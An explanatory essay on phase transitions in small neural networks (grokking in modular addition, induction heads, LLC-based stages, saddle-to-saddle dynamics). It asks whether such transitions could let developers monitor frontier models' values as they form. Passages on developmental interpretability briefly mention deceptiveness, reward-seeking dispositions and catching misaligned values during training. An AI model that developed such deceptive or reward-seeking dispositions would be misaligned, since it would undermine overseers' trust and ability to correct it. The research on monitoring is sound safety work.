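# Whether phase transitions in small models tell us how frontier models acquire values and goals

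## What is a phase transition in training, and why might it matter for a model's values?

In physics, a phase transition is a sudden change in the state of a material while some condition varies slowly, as when cooling water turns to ice. Machine-learning researchers use the term when a neural network seems to change little for a long stretch of training, then quickly acquires an ability or changes its internal organisation. In small networks that learn a simple, known task, researchers can sometimes trace the change to the parts of the network that produce it. Some hope that frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, form their values and goals in similar transitions, so that developers who monitor a model's internals could catch a bad value or goal as it forms. That hope rests on several separate claims, which are harder to tell apart because people use "phase transition"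 for at least three different things.

### How training produces a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between simple units. *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra, describes how a language model starts with random weights and becomes fluent after trillions of tiny adjustments, made as it repeatedly tries to predict the next word of a text. The loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, makes the adjustment, and repeats with another batch. If every possible setting of the weights is a location in a landscape, and the loss is the height of the ground there, then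 training moves downhill.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that the developer saves during training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to work out when something in the model changed. Saphra notes that companies rarely let outsiders see intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Most public knowledge of how models develop therefore comes from small models and the few larger ones whose developers release checkpoints, which is why researchers need to argue from small models to frontier ones.

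Frontier models are trained in several stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a chosen dataset, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs and the training process rewards some and penalises others. The reward may track human preferences (RL from human feedback) or depend on whether an answer in mathematics or code is correct (RL with verifiable rewards). A value could in principle form at any of these stages, each of which puts a different pressure on the weights. Pre-training favours accurate prediction, supervised fine-tuning favours imitation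 of the examples, and RL favours whatever the grader scores highly.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do, such as write a working program. A disposition is a stable tendency to act one way across many situations, such as honesty or a habit of seeking reward. Values and goals are dispositions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) uses "propensity" for much the same thing, and gives the example of an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks. If the system favours one gender when it hands out responsibility, its assignments will be unfair or inefficient. More skill at scheduling would not fix this, because the system can already find the best assignments when gender plays no part.

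Abilities and propensities also need different measurements. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, a subject of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and a sets the steepness of the curve, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve, σ(a(θ − l)), by a falling one, σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product, so that success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model will choose the chance of $500 and an over-cautious one will take the $10, and both do worse than a model whose θ lies between the limits.

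The best-known phase transitions are gains in ability, where the loss falls and accuracy rises. A model's honesty or interest in power has no such fixed relation to the loss. Either may rise, fall or fluctuate during training, depending on which behaviour the data and the grader reinforce.

Tests for dispositions are also newer than tests for skills. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released test items for 28 propensities, ten of which are values from human psychology, such as benevolence, security and power. One language model wrote the 8,376 items and labelled each with the range of the propensity in which the intended answer is right. A second model then rated the items without seeing the labels. Its range matched the label exactly for 30.5% of the items and was within one level at both ends, on a seven-level scale, for 83.2%. This checked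 the items and did not measure any model's values. Still, noise in a test carries over to any graph of a value during training, and enough noise can hide a jump or create a false one.

### Three things called a phase transition

In October 2023, a new research organisation called Timaeus announced on the forum LessWrong that it aimed to make AI safer using singular learning theory. This branch of mathematical statistics studies models, including neural networks, in which many different weight settings can give the same behaviour. A sceptical commenter asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in the training of networks larger than toy models. The commenter granted that S-shaped loss curves were common, but said that such a curve need not be a phase transition in the physicist's sense. For example, the curve might be S-shaped during the formation of induction heads,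 which continue a pattern by looking up what followed it earlier in the text, simply because several parts have to work together before any of them is much use. A proponent of the research replied with two definitions stricter than an S-shaped loss curve, so the term has three senses that need to be distinguished.

The S-shaped curve only describes a graph in which some quantity stays nearly flat, changes quickly, and flattens out again. A safer name is "abrupt change", meaning that a measured quantity moves through most of its range in a short stretch of training, whatever the cause.

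The term "dynamical transition" describes the path that training takes through the loss landscape. A critical point is a point where the landscape is flat, so SGD slows down near it. In a dynamical transition, training is influenced by one critical point for some time, then leaves it and is influenced by another. In the clearest case, the loss shows two plateaus with a drop between them. The proponent allowed that larger systems may show no clear plateau, though it might still be reasonable to think of critical points as governing the path. Without plateaus, it takes much more work to distinguish a dynamical transition from an S-curve with some other cause.

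A Bayesian transition is a shift in probability between regions of weight space as the number of examples, n, grows, not a change during a training run. Instead of searching for one good setting of the weights, Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution and assigns every possible setting a probability according to how well it accounts for the examples. With few examples, most of the probability lies in regions that are simple but fit rather badly. As n grows, poor fit lowers a region's probability more, and past a critical n most of the probability can shift to a region that fits better and is more complex. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this complexity by how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens. A result called the free energy formula describes how complexity trades off against fit.

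The proponent took both definitions from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which studies a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the six. Each input thus corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and at many of the critical points the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. The hexagon has the lower loss (0.048 against 0.069). It also has the higher LLC (8.5 against 7), because three parameters that are free in the pentagon must take particular values in the hexagon.

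In theory, the most probable region should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues found the switch between 600 and 700 when they drew samples from the distribution. When they trained the same network with SGD, the loss fell in steps while the estimated LLC rose. These runs moved among several kinds of four-sided figure, and some then reached the pentagon, but none was seen to go from the pentagon to the hexagon, which was the clearest Bayesian transition in the system. Chen and colleagues state that there is no necessary relation between Bayesian transitions and the dynamical transitions that occur in training. However, they propose the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that whenever a dynamical transition does occur, a Bayesian one exists between the same two regions. Their analysis supported this for most of the dynamical transitions they saw and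 was inconclusive for two.

The proponent in the Timaeus thread conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks larger than toy models, but thought one could be reasonably confident they exist. The proponent suggested checking for a transition by estimating the LLC before and after a change to see whether it had gone up. The commenter replied that they wished people who write "phase transition" would say whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something more precise.

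The term has not become much more precise since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, says it uses the term broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or in internal representations. It adds that the two kinds of shift need not coincide or be equally sharp. For example, a skill can appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it has been developing for a long time.

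### The hope of developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), a forum post by the founders of Timaeus, set out the research programme behind the group in July 2023. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field the founders were building on, mostly take a finished network apart to see how it works. The founders proposed studying the network as it develops, one phase transition at a time, much as a biologist explains an organism by following the embryo.

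For safety, they wanted methods that detect when a structural change happens during training, trace it to a subset of the weights, and relate it to existing structures. Researchers would then know when and where to apply other tools. Ideally, developers could prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness from forming, or could abort the run.

Barez and colleagues give the usual reason for studying phase transitions. If a capability can appear after a small amount of further training, tests on an intermediate checkpoint offer little assurance about the final model. A developer who tests regularly can see where things are heading while change is slow, but extrapolation fails at a jump. This is a good reason to worry about transitions where they occur, though it gives no reason to expect that values form in them.

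The founders' working hypothesis was that "enough emerges this way" for transitions to serve as the field's organising principle, though they did not claim that networks learn everything through transitions. They called testing this hypothesis an immediate priority. The post lists ways the programme could fail, including that transitions turn out to be too rare or too frequent to be useful. Three months later, Timaeus said the strongest criticism it knew of was that it was not yet clear how common transitions are, or whether they are a good target for alignment work. It added that crude measurements might miss transitions that do exist.

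They also conjectured that most of what people call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in the Bayesian sense used in singular learning theory. They argued that both depend on the geometry of the same loss landscape. They admitted that the status of transitions over training time was unclear, since a single run resembles a single particle, and physics has no phase transitions of single particles. The conjecture matters in practice because the LLC and related quantities come from the Bayesian theory, whereas a developer has one training run to watch.

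The hedge "enough" applies to knowledge and computation. In the post, Hoogland and colleagues mention values only when discussing alignment, as something a developer might prevent from forming. They don't separately argue that values form the way circuits do (a circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation).

### From toy models to frontier values

To get from the polygons to a monitor for a frontier model's values, one needs something like the following five claims.

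1. *The transitions in small models are real.* Something inside the network reorganises, and the jump is more than a product of the chosen measure or an accident of one run. The claim fails if a different measure of the same change shows a smooth slope and the internals show nothing sudden either.

2. *Their causes persist at scale.* A small model may see the same few thousand examples many times over, under settings chosen to bring the effect out. A frontier model reads an enormous variety of text and learns a great many things at once. If the cause lies in the special conditions of the small experiment, the transition may disappear in the large one, or overlap with so many others that no single event stands out.

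3. *Models learn dispositions as they learn skills.* A skill such as modular addition has a right answer and a compact mechanism. A value shows itself across thousands of unlike situations, and a model might pick it up piecemeal, or already have the makings of several and merely come to favour one. The claim can fail even if every skill in the model arrives by a transition.

4. *The change leaves a visible signal.* Some quantity that researchers can compute from a checkpoint has to move when the disposition forms, and by enough to stand out from everything else that is changing. A disposition spread thinly over a large share of the weights might never produce such a movement.

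5. *Someone can read the signal in time.* It is one thing to find a signal in saved checkpoints once the outcome is known (retrospective detection) and another to call the change before it happens (prospective detection). The second requires knowing beforehand which quantity to watch and what level should cause alarm, and computing it cheaply enough, and often enough, to act while the run is still going.

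The inference needs all five claims, so doubts about them add up, though not as fast as they would if the claims were independent. For example, a cause that persists at scale makes a visible signal more likely. A single false claim would not rule out everything the founders hoped for. If only the third claim is false, the same methods could still warn of dangerous capabilities. A monitor that tracks a disposition directly at each checkpoint could work even if the first two claims are false, provided that the disposition shows up in something measurable and somebody has decided how much drift is too much.

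## What do the small-model experiments show?

The first of the five claims is the easiest to test because researchers can train a small network many times, save as many checkpoints as they like, and examine how the finished network works inside. They have done this most thoroughly for two skills, adding numbers and continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. In both cases something measurable changes abruptly, but the network's internals change less abruptly, and the timing of that internal change depends considerably on which part of the mechanism one measures.

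### Grokking in modular addition

"Grokking" is when a network memorises its training examples early on but only much later generalises, meaning that it gets new examples right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They taught it addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 comes round to 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training questions) and tested it on the rest.

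Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until roughly epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy alone gave no sign of the coming rise for thousands of epochs. The same thing happened in five runs with different random seeds.

To find out what had happened, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm of the finished network from its weights and activations. It turns addition into rotation:

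1. For each input number a, the network produces cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency w is a multiple of 2π/113, so 113 steps always lead back to the start.
2. It combines the coordinates of the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This amounts to turning the point for a through the angle for b.
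3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies. The main network used five, the multiples 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The last step matters because a single frequency hardly separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong one, which scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The wrong answers that score almost as high differ from one frequency to another, so the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

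The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five cut it by 70%. The network's last hidden layer also contained ten directions corresponding to a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing.

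Knowing the algorithm, the researchers could look for it in earlier checkpoints, using two progress measures they defined. Restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed from the outputs. A network that has memorised its answers hardly needs these frequencies, so a rise in excluded loss means the network has come to depend on the circuit.

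Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorised its training data. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses both stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means that the general circuit was growing throughout the plateau. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the network lost its memorised answers, and test loss suddenly dropped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to related operations, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the general one. A nearly complete general circuit therefore does little for test performance until it can compete with the memorised solution.

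Weight decay, a common part of training, keeps pulling every weight towards zero. Once the circuit can answer the training questions with smaller weights, the memorised answers are no longer needed, and weight decay removes them. With less weight decay, the network took much longer to grok, and without weight decay or a similar pressure, it did not grok at all.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking, "rather than being a sudden shift", is a gradual strengthening of one mechanism followed by the removal of another. The new circuit did form gradually, but the cleanup also caused abrupt changes inside the network. The sum of the squared weights fell steeply, and the first and last layers quickly came to rely on far fewer frequencies. The first claim therefore holds here, though in a slightly odd form, because the fast change was the removal of the old solution after the new one had developed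 slowly.

### Induction heads in language models

Induction heads are a better guide than modular addition to what might happen in a large model, because they form in models trained on ordinary text rather than on a puzzle set by researchers. An attention head is a component that, at each position in a text, picks out earlier positions and copies information from them. An induction circuit needs two attention heads in different layers.

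In the sequence A B C A B ?, each letter stands for any token (a word or piece of a word). A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the second B, the induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and raises the probability of C as the next token. Unlike a table of which tokens usually follow which, this rule works for any A, B and C, including in sequences that never occurred in training.

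*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training to find out whether induction heads account for in-context learning. The paper defines in-context learning as a model predicting better as the preceding text gets longer. Its in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

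In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th positions was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. At that gap, the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The gap was similar for models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, which is perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models, and the loss curve showed a small bump there. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit, had no bump and never learned much from context.

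Olsson and colleagues checked that the change was not an artefact. The result held for tokens other than the 50th and 500th, no scheduled change in the training settings fell in the window, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. They also looked at single predictions in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the window, a model was much better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs in the text, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

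All this shows only that the heads and the skill appear together. Perhaps the models learn at this point to pass information between layers in general, and both follow from that. So the researchers intervened on the formation of the circuit. A head finds earlier positions by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. Normally nothing in the key at position j tells a first-layer head which token came before. In the "smeared key" models, each head could blend in the key from one position back:

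new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets the mixing weight s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. This change builds into every head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With it, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Making the circuit easier to build moved the transition, which is much better evidence of a causal link between the circuit and in-context learning than matching curves are.

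The evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning is weaker for larger models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their full-scale models. They had only 15 checkpoints for some of those models, and they describe their evidence there as correlational.

Later work used a smaller task to study the event more precisely. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a model has to choose the right label from examples in its context. It first learns to guess between the two labels that appear there, ignoring the other three. Then the loss drops suddenly to almost zero and accuracy reaches 99.99%. The progress measure, "induction strength", is a head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. It rises as the loss drops.

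Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem further by using a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples it. In this simplified setting, researchers can therefore work out theoretically how the timing of a transition depends on the data.

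### Stages found with the local learning coefficient

In the experiments so far, researchers had to know what to look for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is attractive because it requires no prior idea of the mechanism. As the tolerance ε on the loss shrinks, the volume of nearby low-loss weights scales as ε^λ, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The LLC is the exponent λ, so halving the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ.

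Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions, so an algorithm estimates the LLC by taking random steps around the checkpoint, biased towards the checkpoint and towards low loss. The estimate is the average rise in loss above the checkpoint's own loss, multiplied by a scaling factor. If many changes to the weights make no difference to the loss, the rise is small and so is the LLC.

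Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided the run into five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned how often each token follows another |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use token positions |
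| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning appeared |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The boundaries are plateaus in the LLC curve. To find them, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked the points where the slope was zero. They also marked points where the steepness reached a local minimum below a set tolerance, since a curve can nearly level off without its slope reaching zero. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure requires no human judgment. It found LM1 to LM4 in all five seeds they tried, though it split LM5 further in three of them.

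The stages in the table are better evidence that development has a repeatable order than that it happens in sudden events. LM4 takes up 17% of the run, and the boundaries between stages are hard to see in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues expected larger models to change more gradually than the toy networks that inspired the method, with only brief pauses between changes.

The theory also has problems. It defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint in the middle of training is rarely at one. The estimates are stable anyway, for reasons nobody has fully worked out. The LLC also fell during LM3, although it rises in the standard account of a Bayesian transition. Checking whether the LLC has risen, as the Timaeus thread proposed, would therefore have missed LM3, the stage in which the first half of the induction circuit formed.

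An LLC for the whole network cannot show where a change takes place. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the LLC of each attention head by varying only that head's weights. The LLC curves of the same small model's 16 heads began similarly and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. In the second layer, heads that carry out a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets, ended with low values, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high ones.

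Wang and colleagues also varied the text on which they measured the loss. The two induction heads had almost identical LLCs on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code, which suggested that it had partly specialised in code. An independent test supported this. When the researchers removed each head in turn, the predictions that suffered most from the loss of that head tended to involve punctuation and syntax. The method is better at ranking heads than at measuring their LLCs, however, because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer.

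Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied this model again with a different method. For each token in its context, and for each head, they measured how strongly small changes to the head's weights that make the model worse overall also worsen its prediction of that token. They call this measure a "susceptibility". A head supports the prediction if these changes worsen it and opposes the prediction if they improve it. The 16 heads give each token 16 susceptibilities, which a standard method reduces to a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar tokens close together.

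The researchers drew the map at four checkpoints. It is long and thin at all four, and they call it a serpent. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 it thickens, as tokens that the induction circuit can predict move away from the others. The susceptibilities behind the map began to change earlier. Those for induction patterns started to rise slowly at around step 2,000 and began to grow fast only some time before step 10,000. The induction heads had also been drawing more strongly on the output of the previous-token heads since about step 2,000.

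The timing of the transition depends on what is measured. The connections between the heads grew from about step 2,000. The previous-token heads showed their characteristic attention pattern from about step 6,500, and the induction heads showed theirs from about step 8,500. In-context learning improved mostly after that. There is a fast phase, but it comes well after the circuit starts to form.

The maps also contained an unexpected structure, a cluster of tokens that separated from the body and later rejoined it as a "spacing fin". The fin consists of spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many came before, so the model seems to have learned to count them. The same general layout appeared in all four seeds. How the counting works is still unknown, and the structure may partly result from how the text was split into tokens. Flattening the data into a map can also distort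 distances, so the exact shape is weak evidence.

### Why these cases are so clean

Knowing the task helped the researchers, because they could test the network on all 12,769 addition questions, each with one right answer. The language models had a far broader task, but induction is a single rule that applies wherever text repeats. It improves a large share of predictions at once, which is why it shows up in the overall loss. Olsson and colleagues remark that a skill such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the loss curve.

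The grokking network also had only two competing solutions, a memorised one and a general one that replaced it during training. This description is slightly too simple, because there can be more than one general solution. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza". A progress measure designed around one of them may be of little use for studying a network that has learned the other.

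Most of the metrics were built for a specific task. Restricted loss requires the five frequencies of the finished network, which aren't known until training ends. The LLC avoids this problem, but Hoogland and colleagues still needed hand-made scores, such as those for token pairs and previous-token attention, to interpret the stages they found. They also expect only large-scale changes to produce separate plateaus.

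Finally, researchers worked out the mechanism afterwards. With the spacing fin, by contrast, researchers can see that a structure formed, and roughly when, but cannot explain how it works. Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort for one small circuit and still gave them no way to predict when the jump would come.

An experiment on a disposition such as honesty would start with few of these advantages.

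### Structures that form and later disappear

The memorised answers in the grokking network were real structure that formed first and then vanished. The opposite can also happen, where a network learns a general solution and then replaces it with a memorised one.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this in transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each problem has a hidden rule, a list of eight numbers used to weight eight inputs and produce an output. The model sees some worked examples, with a little noise added, and must predict the next output. During training, the rules come from a fixed pool of M rules. One solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the examples alone and so works for any rule. The other is to memorise the pool and work out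 which of its rules best fit the examples. Memorising the pool gives more accurate predictions on the training problems but less accurate ones on problems with new rules.

The networks ended up close to the memorised solution with pools of up to 128 rules, and close to ridge regression with pools of 362 or more. With pools of 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and their loss on new rules fell before rising again. The networks had learned to generalise when this loss was lowest, but a researcher who looked only at that checkpoint would have been wrong to conclude the same about the final model.

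Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off between fit and complexity that governs Bayesian transitions. The favoured solution is the one that minimises approximately n × loss + LLC × ln n, where n is the number of examples. The complex solution therefore takes over from the simple one when (ln n)/n falls below the difference in loss divided by the difference in LLC. In an invented example where the losses differ by 0.01 and the LLCs by 20, the switch comes at about 20,000 examples.

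Their measurements fit this fairly well. The LLC of the memorised solution initially grew with pool size, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the size where the detour began. But the argument is an analogy, because n in the formula is not training time. It also implies that every network with a finite pool should eventually abandon ridge regression. None above the threshold did, and Carroll and colleagues do not settle why.

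A model can also get worse in one respect while improving on average. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model, with 50,000 parameters, on similar regression problems. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, its average loss and its performance on typical inputs kept improving, while its in-context learning got worse on unusually large inputs.

A component may even change its function during training. Wang and colleagues found that one first-layer head in their language model helped to predict a set of common token sequences at step 8,500, but was involved in closing brackets by the end of training. They think it had switched to passing information to a second-layer head. A label that was correct when the head first specialised would have been out of date by the end of the run, so anyone who identifies a component at one checkpoint has to check later that it still does the same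 thing.

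## What makes a change abrupt, and does it require a small model?

In the grokking network, test loss fell suddenly because weight decay removed the answers the network had memorised. This can only happen if the network trains on the same examples often enough to memorise them. Researchers have proposed two other causes that don't need repeated examples. A skill may depend on several parts that are of little use separately, or a complex solution may replace a simple one once there is enough data to justify the extra complexity. Neither cause depends directly on the number of weights in the model. Size matters indirectly, because it affects the weights' starting values and how many other things the model learns at the same time.

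### Parts that are useful only together

The simplest example has two adjustable numbers, a and b, whose product should equal 1. They could stand for the two heads of an induction circuit, each of which needs the other. The loss is

L = (1 − ab)²/2

Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. If the steps are very small, training approaches a smooth motion called gradient flow:

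da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The delay comes from the factor b in the first equation and the factor a in the second. While b is close to zero, improving a hardly reduces the loss, so a hardly changes. Likewise, b hardly changes while a is close to zero.

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal. Let u = ab, which is then a². Its rate of change is 2a × da/dt, or 2a²(1 − u), so

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

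The solution is an S-curve, u/(1 − u) = [u₀/(1 − u₀)] × e^(2t), where u₀ is the starting value. If a and b both start at 0.01, u starts at 0.0001. It reaches 10% of its final value at t ≈ 3.5, half at t ≈ 4.6 and 90% at t ≈ 5.7. Most of the change therefore takes about 2.2 units of time, after 3.5 units in which almost nothing seems to happen.

If b is instead fixed at 1 from the start, the equation for a becomes da/dt = 1 − a, so a rises fastest at the beginning and there is no plateau. The "smeared key" experiment similarly built half of the induction circuit into the model, and in-context learning arrived earlier.

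Each tenfold reduction in u₀ adds about 1.15 to the wait but leaves the length of the jump almost unchanged at about 2.2. Multiplying more numbers together lengthens the wait much more. With three numbers that all start at 0.01 and a loss of (1 − abc)²/2, the product takes about 99 units of time to reach one half but still goes from 10% to 90% in about 2, so the change would look almost vertical on a graph of the whole run.

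However, in the two-part example, the change is steady when plotted as ln(u/(1 − u)), which is called the log-odds when u is a probability. This quantity rises in a straight line with slope 2 throughout. Someone who measured u accurately at t = 1 and t = 2, when it is still below 1%, could predict when the jump would come. In a real network, they would need to know which quantity corresponds to u and measure it despite considerable noise.

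*Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified attention model whose weights start at a small size ε. In the first stage, which takes time of order ln(1/ε), the weights outside the attention mechanism line up along a single direction. The attention weights stay about as small as they began, because attention cannot affect the output until the other weights have grown. The time scales the same way in the two-number example, where u reaches one half at almost exactly ln(1/ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01.

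The multiplication can also come from how a model is scored rather than from its mechanism. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a transformer with about 2 million parameters on puzzles in which potions turn one stone into another. The model had to infer the effect of a potion that the examples left out. Its accuracy is the product of three probabilities: that it picks one of the eight stones in the current puzzle, that it picks from the correct half of those eight, and that it picks the right stone given the correct half.

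The model learned to stay within the eight stones by about epoch 100. By epoch 240 it could find the right stone within the correct half, but it was still choosing between the halves at random, so overall accuracy stayed at about 50%. It learned to choose the correct half by about epoch 320. Before that, its choice of half was worse than chance for a while, because it had learned to pick a neighbour of the starting stone and two of the three neighbours are in the wrong half.

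A combined effect can change abruptly even when each part changes gradually. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour and their contributions were largely additive. Only the combined effect changed sharply.

### From one saddle to the next

The point a = b = 0 is a critical point of the loss, so gradient flow that starts exactly there never moves. The loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, so the point is a saddle rather than a minimum. Training that starts near a saddle leaves it slowly and then speeds up. A larger network has many saddles, and if training passes near several in turn, the loss curve looks like a staircase. This is called "saddle-to-saddle dynamics", and each step is a dynamical transition.

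Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain where the saddles come from. They measure a network's width in units, which may be neurons, attention heads or the filters of an image network. A two-unit network can reproduce the best solution a one-unit network can find, for example by setting the second unit to zero. This copy is also a critical point of the wider network, and usually a saddle, because the second unit could still reduce the loss. A network with a hundred units may therefore linger near a one-unit solution, then near a two-unit solution, and so on.

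For this to happen, the extra units must not interfere while the first ones learn. Zhang and colleagues found two ways this happens in two-layer networks.

In linear networks, whether a change is abrupt depends on the data. The weights for each input-output pattern grow roughly as e^(st), where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time the network has learned the strongest pattern (strength s₁), the weights for the next strongest (strength s₂) have grown to about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). If ε = 0.01 and the second pattern is half as strong as the first, its weights have reached only about 0.1, so the network learns it clearly later. If the second pattern is 90% as strong, its weights have reached about 0.63, and the network learns both at almost the same time.

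In a simplified form of self-attention, whether a change is abrupt depends on the random starting weights, because a unit that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at v = 0.01 reaches v = 1 at t = 99, by which time a unit that started at v = 0.008 has only reached v = 0.038.

According to this theory, saddle-to-saddle dynamics does not require a small network. It requires starting weights that are small or specially structured, and some reason for one pattern or unit to get well ahead of the others. In simulations, adding units made little difference to linear networks but shortened the plateaus in self-attention, because the leading units are closer together when more starting values are drawn at random. Making the patterns in the data more equal in strength shortened the plateaus in both. Larger random starting weights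 also shortened them, although the network still learned roughly in order of complexity.

It is less clear how far this extends to deep networks. Zhang and colleagues analyse the path of training only for two-layer networks, and offer simulations and a conjecture for deeper ones. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that when a common type of deep network leaves the saddle at zero along the best escape route, a single direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) states that establishing saddle-to-saddle dynamics for the whole of training is an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

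Recent work has brought the theory closer to language models. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies attention with several heads on a task where some earlier positions in the sequence matter more than others. It finds saddle-to-saddle learning there too, but capturing how the heads interact requires an analysis that lets all the heads and their weights change together, rather than one that freezes some of the weights to simplify the problem.

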